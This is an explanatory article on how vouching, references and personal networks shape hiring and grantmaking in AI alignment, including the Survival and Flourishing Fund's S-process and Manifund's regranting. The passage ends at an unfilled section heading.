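# Vouching, references and trust networks in alignment hiring and grantmaking

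## What vouching is and why alignment leans on it

AI alignment is the study of how to make advanced AI systems act as people intend. It is the core of the wider field of AI safety, which also includes testing, security and policy. Both fields are small, and many of their jobs and grants depend partly on what trusted people say about a candidate. When someone vouches for a candidate, they tell a decision-maker that the candidate is good at the work or can be trusted with money, and they put some of their own reputation behind the claim.

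Suppose a funder has money for one more grant and two proposals to choose between. One sets out a new line of research and reads well, but nobody in the office has heard of the author. The other is a sensible but ordinary extension of existing work, but a colleague who worked with the applicant for a year praises her warmly.

The colleague's praise is a *vouch*, a statement that another person is able or trustworthy, made by someone who stakes some reputation on it. A *reference* is an assessment that the evaluator requests from someone who has worked with the candidate, such as the applicant's old supervisor. If the funder contacts someone the applicant did not name, that is a *back-channel reference*. If the colleague had proposed her for the grant in the first place, that would have been a *referral*, and if he had only put her in touch with the funder, it would have been a *warm introduction*.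 The praised applicant is an *insider*, someone already known to the evaluators or to people they trust. The funder could instead disregard who knows whom and put both proposals through *formal review*, in which a panel or a scoring scheme judges them against stated criteria.

Other funders may already have rejected a good proposal that is still looking for money, and they may have had reasons to. This is a risk in formal review, which seems to favour applicants the funder doesn't know. *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Linch, 2023) describes anonymised cases from the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants for work on the long-run future, especially AI risk. One academic requested funding for what the application called a new line of research. Linch asked around until a respected scientist in a neighbouring field explained that it was a common one.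 Another applicant sounded smart and had a promising plan, but had taken an earlier grant from the fund and produced no results and no explanation.

Funders seldom publish such findings. The findings may rest on private information, they take time to write up, and the prospect of publicity would put off future applicants. Funders therefore share them in conversation, and a new donor who doesn't know whom to ask doesn't hear them. Several donors told the fund that they had backed a project because they felt sure the fund would also back it, but more slowly. In some of those cases, the fund had already rejected the project.

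Linch also gives a counterexample, in which another grantmaker funded an applicant whose history raised a few mild worries, apparently without checking them. As far as Linch could later tell, none of the worries came true.

### A small field with few funders

About 1,100 people worked full-time at AI safety organisations in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 of the 1,100 did technical research, and the rest worked on governance, policy and advocacy. The count is rough and probably low, since it misses academics who do relevant work under another label. Olson (2026) estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people concerned with safety at the AI companies themselves might fit on one transatlantic flight.

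Funding has grown faster than headcount. Coefficient Giving, by far the largest funder, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, when it changed its name to reflect a growing number of other donors (*2025 Letter from the CEO*).

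Four other bodies come up repeatedly in the sections that follow:

- The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, joined in 2026 by Moskovitz, on the advice of part-time recommenders who work through a procedure called the S-process.
- Manifund is a platform on which applicants post proposals in public, and some of its money goes out by regranting, in which trusted individuals spend a budget at their own discretion.
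- The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million between 2017 and its closure in August 2026, when EA Funds, its parent, launched the Transformative AI Fund in its place.
- MATS is a training programme that pairs new alignment researchers with established mentors, and it selects from a large pool of applicants.

For the most part, a stranger cannot reach this money by applying. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen funders, with best-guess figures for 2026 that add up to about $1.85 billion (some of it counted twice, where one funder gives through another). The six that take general applications account for about $140 million, or 8 per cent. That share understates access somewhat, because Coefficient Giving runs open calls for particular kinds of project and its capacity-building team takes a general application. Still, Coefficient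 Giving finds most of its grants through its own research. Macroscopic, a Swiss foundation planning to give up to $100 million this year, does not answer most of the proposals it receives.

A funder that goes looking for projects has to look somewhere, and the likeliest place is among people it knows. Stein-Perlman (2026), in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, advises new grantmakers to work out which projects should exist and then bring them about, and adds that most great ideas come from one's network. (He also warns that many of his points are armchair observations, so this is advice and not a finding.)

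Much of that network predates the money. Alignment grew up alongside effective altruism and the rationalist community. Effective altruists try to work out where their money or careers will do the most good. The rationalist community formed around the website LessWrong and an interest in clear reasoning, and it took up the risks of AI early. Coefficient Giving grew out of a partnership with GiveWell, an effective-altruist charity evaluator, and the LTFF began as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Many alignment researchers belong to neither community, but the funders mostly come from them. The July 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been around for a long time. AI's new prominence had not yet brought in many newly persuaded donors.

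The same names therefore recur in different roles. Oliver Habryka helped manage the LTFF and in July 2026 announced Lightcone Commons, a new funding platform whose first backers included Tallinn, Moskovitz and the LTFF; he is also one of its evaluators. JueYan Zhang runs his own fund and sits on the board that advises Schmidt Sciences on AI safety. FAR.AI, a research organisation, named Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among its principal supporters in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). In a network this tight, an evaluator can usually find someone who knows an insider, but a referee may also depend on the same funders as the person they are describing, or may one day want to hire that person. Either can influence what the referee is willing to say.

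### Why evaluators ask about the person

People rely on vouching partly because alignment work is hard to judge from the outside, and few people can judge it at all. *EA is vetting-constrained* (2019), first posted anonymously to avoid endangering projects that needed funding, describes two startups that sought grants. One got as far as an interview before the funder turned it down. The funder said it lacked the expertise to evaluate such projects and added that "we rely more on the strength and quality of references". The other startup approached at least four funders. Three deferred to the fourth, which kept postponing its answer.

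One commenter on that post said the real shortage is the time of senior people with both expertise and good judgement. A grantmaker considering an ambitious alignment project has to consult them, and junior experts hesitate to endorse anything complicated. Another commenter doubted that expertise matters so much, since venture capitalists are rarely leading authorities on what they fund and look mainly at the founding team. That may well be right, but it hardly reduces the need for vouching, because an evaluator who chooses projects by their team needs to know what the team is like.

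Not everyone in 2019 agreed that vetting was the constraint. A manager of the EA Meta Fund, which supported effective altruism's infrastructure, reported that its first open round drew fewer applications than expected and left time to spare. The fund backed roughly a quarter of those applications. Before that round, all its grantees had come through the managers' personal networks.

Funders and employers are certainly short of time now. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main thing preventing it from doing more. Manifund counts 43 grant staff on Coefficient Giving's AI teams, so $1 billion a year comes to about $23 million each. A typical grant there now needs active approval from one person besides the investigator, and a $10 million grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute went through 12 days after the first conversation. Tsimerman has a Fields Medal,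 which settles some questions that a funder would otherwise ask referees, but few applicants have a comparable credential. In a much smaller round of $1 million, grantmaking.ai, a project housed at Manifund, funded 33 of 581 applications. Employers also have many applications to review. One received 670 for a single post, and reported times for each candidate's first screening range from thirty seconds to about five minutes.

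Many of those applicants have little to show yet. The LTFF's average grant was a little over $40,000, and for many people and organisations it was their first grant. Someone who has just left a degree or another career may have no alignment papers or earlier grants, so a former supervisor's opinion can be the most relevant evidence about them. Long experience elsewhere does not always help, because some hiring teams find it hard to judge credentials from outside the field.

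A funder also can't easily check its choices against results. A piece of alignment research may matter only for systems that nobody has built yet, and any benefit from a fieldbuilding grant comes through the later careers of the people it reached. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* recommends specialised funds to donors in this area partly because impact is so hard to measure, but donors must then trust the fund's managers. One of the LTFF's managers wrote in *Closing the LTFF* (2026) that the fund's track record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, so a new team ought not to inherit the name.

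The remaining reason for relying on vouching is fear of doing harm. A venture capitalist can lose only the money invested, but a grant to a careless or dishonest person may damage other people's work. Linch's list of grounds for rejection includes credible evidence of plagiarism, faked data and mistreatment of colleagues, which applicants are unlikely to disclose. Stein-Perlman tells grantmakers to fear any plan that amounts to "empower this sketchy person and hope they do good things".

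A commenter from Manifund, replying to Linch, argued that how much this should count depends on how outcomes are distributed. If one project in a hundred does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each, and the rest do nothing, funding all hundred yields a net gain of 600. A cautious funder who screens out the one great project does worse than one who funds everything. If instead two projects do 1,000 units of good each and three do 1,000 units of harm each, funding everything loses 1,000, and careful filtering becomes worthwhile. The commenter suspected that alignment resembles the first case and that the best projects often look unpromising at first. Manifold, a prediction-market company, had looked "pretty sketchy" when it applied for early funding, and the startup accelerator Y Combinator had turned it down. Nobody has measured the real distribution, so the disagreement depends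 partly on temperament.

### Three questions for the evidence

These reasons explain why evaluators rely on people they trust, but they don't show that doing so picks better people. The essay *EA is too reliant on personal connections* argues that the practice works less well as a community grows, because each member knows a smaller share of it. The community then either makes worse decisions or splits into groups small enough for everyone to know one another. A person inside such a group would find this hard to notice. The essay adds that a system built on personal trust is easier to exploit. The 2022 collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major effective-altruist donor, made that worry concrete. Defenders reply that personal connections help people make decisions quickly and with little effort, and turn up good projects.

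Settling this takes evidence on three separate questions, which arguments about vouching tend to run together.

If a vouch carries information, people with strong recommendations should go on to do better work than people with weak ones. They might not, because referees may praise everyone, praise their friends, or judge talent poorly.

A recommendation adds to formal review only if it leads to better decisions than the panel would make from the application alone. If the panel has already read an applicant's excellent research, a letter accurately calling her an excellent researcher changes nothing. Linch's cases suggest that private knowledge can add a good deal, especially about broken commitments and misconduct. But Linch chose them partly because they bear on downside risk, and they don't show how often asking around improves a decision.

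Relying on vouching can shut out able people whom nobody in the network knows, and the work they would have done is lost. This loss is hard to see because funders follow the people they chose and rarely the ones they passed over. Even recommendations that predict well can cause it if only some candidates can get them. The LTFF's managers knew about the problem. *Closing the LTFF* highlights the value of preserving a well-known place where people with early-stage projects could apply at any time "without needing an introduction". EA Funds has promised that the successor fund will stay open in the same way, and expects a meaningful share of its best grants to go to projects it would not have known to ask for. By the start of November 2026, the new fund had not published any grants, so there was no way to check.

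## How the Survival and Flourishing Fund turns recommenders' judgments into grants

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, funds most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) grants but does not judge most of the proposals himself. He picks recommenders whose judgement he trusts, they rate the applications numerically, and software turns those ratings into grants. SFF has distributed over $152 million since 2019, according to Longterm Wiki's *Survival and Flourishing Fund*.

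Andrew Critch, Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed this procedure, the S-process. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations* explains that the S stands for simulation. The software shows participants where the money would go if they changed their figures, or if Tallinn relied more on one of them and less on another. Of the two groups of trusted people who take part, *Speculators* make quick early grants, which also admit an application to the next round, and *Recommenders* then compare the admitted applications over several months.

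### Getting past the Speculators

An applicant fills in one form, which also serves as a request for a Speculation Grant. Any Speculator can approve the request alone, sometimes within a week. In February 2025, *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* reported about 40 Speculators with an average budget of around $500,000 each. Tallinn or one of SFF's advisors chooses the Speculators, who may stay anonymous. Eighteen had agreed to be named.

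A Speculation Grant is an advance on the amount the Recommenders later settle on. If that amount is more than the Speculator gave, SFF pays the difference. An organisation with a $50,000 Speculation Grant and a $120,000 recommendation gets another $70,000. If the recommendation is only $20,000, the organisation keeps the $50,000 and gets nothing more.

An application without a Speculation Grant is not guaranteed consideration in the round. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter that covers AI and served as a Recommender in 2021, 2024 and 2025, put the minimum grant at $10,000 in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (2024). A Recommender can also admit an application directly by "whitelisting" it, which SFF describes as rare.

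The Survival and Flourishing Fund reports that over 95 per cent of the applications *evaluated* in past rounds had a Speculation Grant. This differs from the share of all applicants who get one. In an invented example, 600 organisations apply, Speculators back 150 of them and Recommenders whitelist another five. Of the 155 applications evaluated, 150 have a Speculation Grant, or 97 per cent, but only a quarter of the applicants got one. The admission rule makes the percentage high almost automatically, so applicants can't use it to estimate their chances.

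The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists no Speculation Grant for nine of the organisations it recommended. Eight of the nine, including university groups at Brown, Berkeley and Vanderbilt, got most or all of their money from the Fairness Track, whose three Recommenders look for ways to use AI to empower the disempowered. Those eight account for about $1.87 million of the track's $2.26 million. Apparently the Fairness Recommenders valued projects that the Speculators had not backed.

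By February 2025, two people who would sit on that year's Fairness Track, Irene Solaiman and Bálint Gyevnár, were also Speculators. Nearly all of the track's money in 2025 went to applications that had a Speculation Grant. Two years of results fit the idea that which applications pass this kind of screening depends on whom the people doing it know, but they can't prove that the new Speculators made the difference.

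In 2026 SFF added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, partly to reach projects that its earlier rounds had not supported. Each round has its own expert Recommenders but no specialist Speculators, so a climate group must first persuade a Speculator from the general list.

### How Speculators gain and lose budget

Someone who vouches for a candidate usually risks a reputation that nobody measures, but SFF tracks a Speculator's reputation as a budget in a spreadsheet. She never holds the money herself. The budget records how far SFF will follow her suggestions, and it rises or falls with the Recommenders' later opinion of her grants.

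SFF explains the rule with a hypothetical example. A Speculator called Alice has a budget of $200,000 and recommends $50,000 for the Beta Institute, which leaves her with $150,000. When the next round closes, the software calculates how much the Recommenders value that $50,000, on a scale where the most valuable dollar in the round counts as one. Alice's grant is worth $33,000, or 66 cents per dollar. Tallinn chooses a total for topping up all the Speculators' budgets, and SFF divides it in proportion to the value of their grants. If his total is three times the combined value of those grants, Alice receives 3 × $33,000 = $99,000. This brings her budget to $249,000, more than she started with.

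The rule rewards a Speculator for doing better than the other Speculators. Let *G* be the total that Speculators granted and *S* the total that Tallinn sets aside for topping up. Let *v* be the value per dollar of Alice's grant and *m* the average value per dollar of everyone's grants. For each dollar she granted, Alice gets back

(*S* / *G*) × (*v* / *m*).

If Tallinn returns exactly what the Speculators spent, *S*/*G* is 1, and Alice gains only if the Recommenders rate her grant above the average. With *v* at 66 cents and *m* at 60 cents, she gets back $55,000 for her $50,000 grant. If *m* were 75 cents, she would get back $44,000. Tallinn can shrink or enlarge the programme by changing *S*. So far the programme has grown, from about $4 million in combined budgets to about $20 million.

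This is an unusually clear incentive to vouch carefully, but the score measures agreement with the Recommenders, not what the project achieves. A Speculator who backs an excellent project loses budget if the Recommenders misjudge it, so sharing their blind spots is an advantage. SFF acknowledges that a Speculator who wants a bigger budget should fund what the next round's Recommenders will rate highly, though she is free to spend on other things.

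Five of the nine Recommenders named in 2025 were also on the list of Speculators. When the software scores a Speculator who is also a Recommender, it first deletes her own valuations so that she can't grade herself. This doesn't help if the other Recommenders think as she does, or if they treat her Speculation Grant as new evidence and so count her opinion twice.

Speculators and Recommenders sometimes disagree. In 2024, the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute had $260,000 in Speculation Grants, but its valuation in the round was $53,000. In 2025, it had $235,000 in Speculation Grants and a valuation of $85,000. Across all organisations, Speculation Grants exceeded the final recommendations by $0.85 million in 2024 and $0.59 million in 2025. These differences were small relative to the two rounds, but they show that Speculators don't merely try to predict what Recommenders will favour.

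### From opinions to dollars

The Recommenders take over after the Speculators finish. SFF and its funders list candidates for the role and invite people from that list. In 2021 Tallinn made the final choice partly at random, after looking for varied outlooks and a mix of new and returning members. Recommenders must at least skim every application that has a Speculation Grant. In 2024 they met three or four times, for three hours each time, and between meetings they read, interviewed applicants and revised their figures.

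Each Recommender gives every application a *marginal utility function*, which shows how valuable one more dollar would be to the project, depending on how much it already has. The first $100,000 might pay for a researcher the project badly needs and the next $100,000 for a nicer office, so the function would start high and then drop. The area under the function is the value of the whole grant.

The shape of these functions affects how applicants behave. In 2021 a Recommender set the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money was useless, and the curve between them, which was a straight line by default. With that default, if a project asked for $100,000 and the Recommender accepted that as the limit, the value of a dollar fell to zero at $100,000. If the project asked for $500,000 and the Recommender accepted that limit, the hundred-thousandth dollar was still worth 80 per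 cent as much as the first. Asking for more therefore made it easier to get the first $100,000. By 2024 Recommenders could draw the function as a series of straight segments, which let Mowshowitz record that a project deserved $100,000 as a high priority and almost nothing beyond that. He still guessed that asking for more helped applicants slightly, though it clearly backfired with at least one Recommender.

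The software then allocates the money $1,000 at a time, with the Recommenders taking turns. On each turn, the $1,000 goes to the project where the Recommender thinks it would do the most good, given what everyone has already allocated. This continues until the budgets run out.

This example shows the effect of taking turns. Two Recommenders, Ana and Ben, have $100,000 each. Three projects, Atlas, Beacon and Compass, can each use up to $100,000. The table gives the value each Recommender puts on a dollar within each project's first $50,000 and within its next $50,000.

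| Project | Ana, first $50,000 | Ana, next $50,000 | Ben, first $50,000 | Ben, next $50,000 | Average, first $50,000 | Average, next $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Beacon | 7 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 6.5 |
| Compass | 6 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 5.5 |

If Ana and Ben pooled their $200,000 and followed the averages, they would fund Beacon's first $50,000 (worth 8 a dollar), then Compass's first (7), Beacon's second (6.5) and Compass's second (5.5). They would have nothing left for Atlas, whose first dollar averages 5.

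When they take turns, Ana puts each $1,000 into Atlas, because even its last dollar is worth 9 to her and nothing else is worth more than 7. Ben spends $50,000 on Beacon and then $50,000 on Compass. Atlas ends up with $100,000 and the other two with $50,000 each. Atlas gets the largest grant even though Ben saw no value in it and it would have been rejected if their judgments had been averaged.

According to its announcements, SFF intends the system to favour projects that at least one Recommender is excited about over projects that everyone is willing to support. The reasoning resembles the argument in the previous section about the one project in a hundred that does most of the good. If such projects look strange to most people, averaging the Recommenders' judgments will keep missing them. The drawback is that one Recommender's mistake or friendship can also be enough to secure a grant.

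If Ana multiplied all her numbers by ten, she would still rank the projects in the same order and spend her own money the same way. But if SFF simply averaged the Recommenders' numbers, anyone who wrote down bigger ones would dominate the result. The *Synthetic Mean Recommender*, a simulated participant that SFF introduced in 2024, therefore uses an average of the real Recommenders' functions, weighted so that each person has equal influence. It takes turns spending its own share of the money.

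If Tallinn moved $20,000 from Ana and $20,000 from Ben to a Synthetic Mean, Ana's remaining $80,000 would still go to Atlas, and the Mean's $40,000 would go to Beacon and Compass. The final amounts would be $80,000 for Atlas, $70,000 for Beacon and $50,000 for Compass. The Mean gives some protection to projects that many people like but nobody strongly favors.

Tallinn decides how much money each Recommender controls in a similar way. For each one, he specifies a function for how much he values letting that person direct another dollar, and he adjusts it during the round. If he gave Ana $50,000 and Ben $150,000 in the original example, Atlas would get $50,000, Beacon $100,000 and Compass $50,000, with no change in anyone's opinion of the projects. An applicant's funding therefore depends on having a Recommender who strongly supports it and on how much Tallinn trusts that Recommender.

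After the 2025 round, SFF used the same functions to simulate budgets $5 million and $15 million larger, and published the results for other donors in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). METR, which tests what advanced AI models can do, would have received another $220,000 in the smaller case and $1.21 million in the larger. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had already done well, would have received another $30,000 or $160,000.

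### The 2025 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) expected to give $10–20 million in 2025 but recommended $34.33 million. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) counted 89 recipient organisations. Six of the twelve Recommenders were on the Main Track, three were on the Fairness Track, and three were on the Freedom Track, which is for uses of AI that strengthen freedom and avoid concentrations of authority. SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) named nine Recommenders, while two on the Main Track and one on the Freedom Track stayed anonymous.

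| | Main Track | Freedom Track | Fairness Track | Synthetic Mean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole round | $14.97M | $13.99M | $1.80M | $3.58M | $34.33M |
| MIRI | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,607,000 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 | $756,000 |

SFF had estimated $2–4 million for the Freedom Track, so its three Recommenders directed at least three times what anyone had planned. They controlled 41 per cent of the round, an average of about $4.7 million each. The Main Track's six averaged $2.5 million and the Fairness Track's three averaged $600,000. (SFF publishes only track totals, so the spread between individuals may have been wider or narrower. In 2021 the Recommender with the largest allocation directed about twice as much as the one with the smallest.)

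Applicants could flag their proposals for the freedom track, the fairness track or both. Proposals flagged for freedom, alone or together with fairness, received $11.82 million from all sources, so at least $2.2 million of the Freedom Recommenders' money went to other proposals. SFF remarked that Recommenders had crossed the boundaries between tracks so often that the tracks meant less than before, but it did not explain why the Freedom Recommenders had ended up with so much. Tallinn sets the deference functions and can make final adjustments, so the most likely reason is that he found their judgements persuasive.

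MIRI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of superhuman AI, got 97 per cent of its recommendation from the Freedom Track. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a policy research institute, got nothing from the Main Track and more from the Synthetic Mean than from any group of people. This is probably, at least partly, the same difference as the one between Atlas and Beacon in the example.

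But the columns show who paid, which can differ from who approved. Because Recommenders take turns and take account of each other's spending, an enthusiast can meet a project's needs before anyone else gets to it. A project that the average Recommender ranked twentieth might have received money from the Mean if an enthusiast had not already funded it. The published totals don't show whether MIRI's zero reflects widespread indifference or mild approval from people who saw that somebody else was paying.

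A comparison with 2024 suggests that the size of a grant depends a lot on how much money is available to its champion. MIRI received $54,000 that year, all from the Freedom Track. Nell Watson and Mowshowitz sat on the track in both years, alongside a third person whom SFF did not name. Mowshowitz explained after the 2024 round that he thought MIRI deserved support but needed more than he had to give and could easily make its case to other donors. The track's total then rose from $3.29 million to $13.99 million, and MIRI's share of it rose almost thirtyfold. The larger budget can't explain all of MIRI's increase, but it removed one of Mowshowitz's reasons for holding back.

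SFF also introduced *matching pledges* in 2025, which complicate the comparison. Organisations could take part of their recommendation as a promise to match outside donations, and the software then raised the evaluations of those organisations to reflect the extra money they would have to attract. Of MIRI's $1,607,000, one or more Speculators had already advanced $215,000, and the remaining $1,392,000 depended on MIRI raising the same amount from others by the end of the year. The Centre for the Governance of AI had $696,000 in pledges that paid 25 cents for each dollar it raised, so it needed nearly $2.8 million in outside donations to collect the full amount.

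### Conflicts of interest and objections

In a small field, people who understand the applicants well often work for one of them. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, both Main Track Recommenders in 2025, lead MIRI. If SFF excluded such people altogether, it would lose their knowledge of every other organisation in the round.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund handles conflicts of interest through recusal. In the 2021 round, Recommenders looked through the applications before the first meeting and declared their conflicts, and the group voted on each one. A Recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the organisation but could not join the rest of the discussion or give the organisation money. The 2025 announcement does not restate these rules. If they still applied, Bourgon and Soares had no part in MIRI's recommendation, and its $46,000 came from other members of the Main Track. The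 announcement also doesn't say whether the Synthetic Mean counts a recused Recommender's missing figures as blanks or as zeros.

Recusal can reduce the money an applicant receives. In 2021 Mowshowitz had to recuse himself from the decision on Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, because he wrote for the site and had a close friend on the staff. He agreed with the ruling but thought it had cost Lightcone a fair amount of money. Because the system rewards enthusiasm, an organisation whose strongest supporter has to abstain may do worse than one whose supporter is equally keen but has slightly weaker ties to it. Recusal also covers only declared ties to applicants. Friendships, shared opinions and membership of the same community are so common in a field this size that no rule could exclude everyone who has them.

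The software also does not distinguish between projects a Recommender considers useless and those they consider dangerous. Ben's zero for Atlas in the example could mean either. In 2021 members could at first keep a grant off the public list by objecting to it, though the grant would still go ahead. They unanimously gave up this power because, if they had kept it, not objecting would have looked like approval. Mowshowitz later suggested letting Recommenders enter negative values that everyone could see.

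SFF now prints an asterisk beside a recommendation that a Recommender publicly disowns, and two asterisks if more than one does. In 2025 Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, was recommended $667,000 with two asterisks, so at least two of the twelve Recommenders had publicly disowned the recommendation. Of that amount, $559,000 came from the Main Track and $108,000 from the Synthetic Mean, which averages the judgments of all twelve.

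Since 2026, grants have faced another check. Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which helps carry them out, can refuse to handle a grant if it believes the risks outweigh the benefits. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) describes a group of outside organisations that SFC consults on some disputed cases. SFC invited organisations it had recommended for funding or worked with before, and asked them to give a positive or negative opinion, or abstain, on 30 to 35 proposed grants. Nine take part, and four agreed to be named: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation.

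The panel has no vote, although SFC at first told Speculators and Recommenders that it did. SFC's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, takes responsibility for the miscommunication. SFC usually tells Speculators and Recommenders how many opinions were positive and how many were negative, but shares individual responses only with its own staff and the funders. Confidentiality lets an organisation criticise another's project frankly, but it also prevents the applicant from answering the criticism or pointing out when the critic is competing for the same money.

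Tallinn makes the final decision, and he can decline a recommendation or fund something that the S-process did not endorse. SFF also announced an Initiative Committee for 2024, which makes grants without asking for proposals. In *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, SFF advised people with a project in mind to use the ordinary application anyway, because it was probably more efficient. Since no one can apply to the committee, its grants depend on what its members already know or hear about.

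### A Recommender's account

Mowshowitz gives the fullest public description of what it is like to be a Recommender. He thought the Speculation Grant requirement had greatly raised the average quality of the applications he read in 2024, and that the new way of drawing utility functions had fixed a real fault. After his first round, he also praised his fellow Recommenders for cooperating honestly when the process gave them plenty of chances to manoeuvre for their favourites. For example, a Recommender who knows that a colleague will fund a favourite they share can leave it to the colleague and spend elsewhere.

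His main complaint was a lack of time. He had well over 100 applications to judge, and his decisions alone determined where roughly $1 million went. Fifteen minutes on each of 120 applications would take 30 hours, before any interviews. For most organisations he read the application once, looked at some of the links, decided that it had little chance of reaching his threshold and entered a rough figure, which still affected the Synthetic Mean. For more promising applicants, he emailed people who might know them, and he phoned some of the applicants. Even for the best ones, he rarely spent more than an hour on the phone.

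Under that pressure he looked for a single signal that would be hard to fake, such as an accomplishment he could check or someone he trusted who worked on the project or vouched for it. On whether this created a problem of insiders and outsiders, he wrote "Oh, hell yes". He tried to correct for it but doubted that he had done enough. He apologised to the outsiders whose projects might have won him over if he had had longer to investigate, and still urged outsiders to apply, because applying takes so little effort compared with the funding it might bring in.

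This is one person's report, and other Recommenders may work differently. It is credible partly because he had no obvious reason to admit it. It also shows that a vouch can decide a grant even in a process that looks mathematical from the outside, because some of the valuations the software combines rest on a trusted acquaintance's word.

The division into tracks made this worse for him in one respect, because he could compare notes with only two others on the Freedom Track, too few to divide up the reading as a larger group might. He noticed applicants following the incentives he had described after the 2021 round. Many now asked for far more than they had ever spent and told a tidy story that connected them to credible people. In response, he marked down requests that seemed too large for the organisation and favoured work that other funders would find hard to understand. In his view, abstract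 mathematics and ambitious policy campaigns remained difficult to support, because organisations have to show results when they return for more money, and long shots usually have none.

### The 2026 round

SFF planned to distribute $20–40 million across all its rounds in 2026. Applications for the main round closed on 22 April, and Speculators had until 6 May to admit them. SFF expected to announce the main-round results in September and the results of its three themed rounds by the end of November. No main-round results had appeared by early October, so the 2025 totals are the latest evidence of how SFF distributes money.

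Habryka's new platform, Lightcone Commons, also uses the S-process. According to Manifund, it aims to run four rounds a year and take up less of everyone's time. Its first recommendations were due on 23 October. Shorter rounds would get money to projects sooner, but they might not reduce the dependence on trusted acquaintances, since Mowshowitz relied on such people most when he had no time to look for anything else.

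## Regranting: giving trusted individuals their own budgets

The S-process combines many people's judgements before any large grant is made. Regranting instead lets one trusted person, the *regrantor*, decide alone. SFF's Speculators have similar freedom, but Recommenders later score the Speculators' grants, whereas nobody scores a regrantor's.

### From the Future Fund to Manifund

The FTX Future Fund brought regranting to the field in 2022. According to Manifund, the Future Fund's programme distributed about $100 million in six months and paid the regrantors for their work. In a review that year, the Future Fund called regranting very promising as a way to find new people and projects. The programme ended after FTX collapsed.

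One of the Future Fund's regrants was a $1 million investment in Manifold, the prediction-market company. Manifold's charitable offshoot, Manifund, began its own regranting programme in 2023 and has run it every year since. The programme started with 14 unpaid regrantors and about $2 million, most of it from one anonymous donor.

The sums are small. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331 grants, worth $5.1 million, from 22 regrantors to 201 projects. SFF recommended almost seven times as much in its 2025 round alone. Between April 2025 and June 2026, Manifund's regrantors made 146 grants and spent $2.0 million of a $2.1 million budget. About half of those grants were $5,000 or less, often for conference travel or a few weeks of someone's time. But ten grants of $50,000 or more made up over 40 per cent of the money.

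### How a regrant works

In 2023 the anonymous donor nominated the regrantors who got the largest budgets, $400,000 each, and Manifund's staff chose those who got $50,000. Manifund (2025) offered each regrantor at least $100,000 for 2025. It looked for people with good taste in projects, at least five hours a month to spare, and contacts in places or subjects that other funders miss. It mostly avoided existing grantmakers because they can already direct money to the projects they like. Donors can support the whole programme, add to the budget of one regrantor they trust, or nominate someone new.

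Anyone can post a proposal on Manifund's website and hope that a regrantor notices it. Regrantors can also approach people who have not applied, and Manifold for Charity's *Process for selecting grantees* allows them to write the proposal on the recipient's behalf. The regrantor commits a sum and publishes an explanation, using a form covering the main points in favour, any reservations, the reason for the amount and any conflicts of interest.

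Manifund then checks that the grant is legal and fits its charitable purpose. It can veto a grant for any reason but says it will "strongly defer to regrantors' judgement". The recipient signs an agreement and withdraws the money. When a project is urgent, this can take less than a week from the regrantor's recommendation.

Anyone can see who gave what to whom in the regranting program, and usually why. SFF's published totals don't show this. The openness is a drawback for applicants who need to explain something private, and in 2023 the program advised them to apply elsewhere.

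### Speed and local knowledge

In October 2023 Joel Becker, a regrantor, heard that Rob Long, who studies whether AI systems could be conscious, was hesitating over a request for a desk and access to models at an AI company. Becker thought the hesitation was absurd and paid $7,200 for five weeks of Long's time, so that Long could do research instead of applying for jobs. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has since raised over $2 million and assessed the welfare of one of Anthropic's models. A large foundation would probably not have considered a grant that small. Longview Philanthropy, for example, rarely looks at anything under $200,000.

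Manifund (2026) generalizes from such cases, arguing that "many people's first $100k of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100k". Someone who works in a field will come across a few excellent opportunities on the job, and a modest budget lets them fund those and stop. A full-time grantmaker who has funded the best projects they know of has to move on to weaker ones. This argument is plausible, but it holds only for regrantors who know of opportunities the professionals don't.

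Supporters also like that one person is responsible for each grant. A committee may reject an unusual project because one member dislikes it, but a regrantor can fund it alone and build a public track record. Manifund wants regrantors with good records to get more money, and sometimes they do. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, had $50,000 in 2023 and received $250,000 the next year.

The record takes time to show results, though. Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)* announced $50,000 increases for two regrantors, Evan Hubinger and Marcus Abramovitch, for their "excellent regrants". The programme was about a month old, so Manifund was rewarding choices it agreed with, much as SFF does with its Speculators.

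### Whom regrantors know

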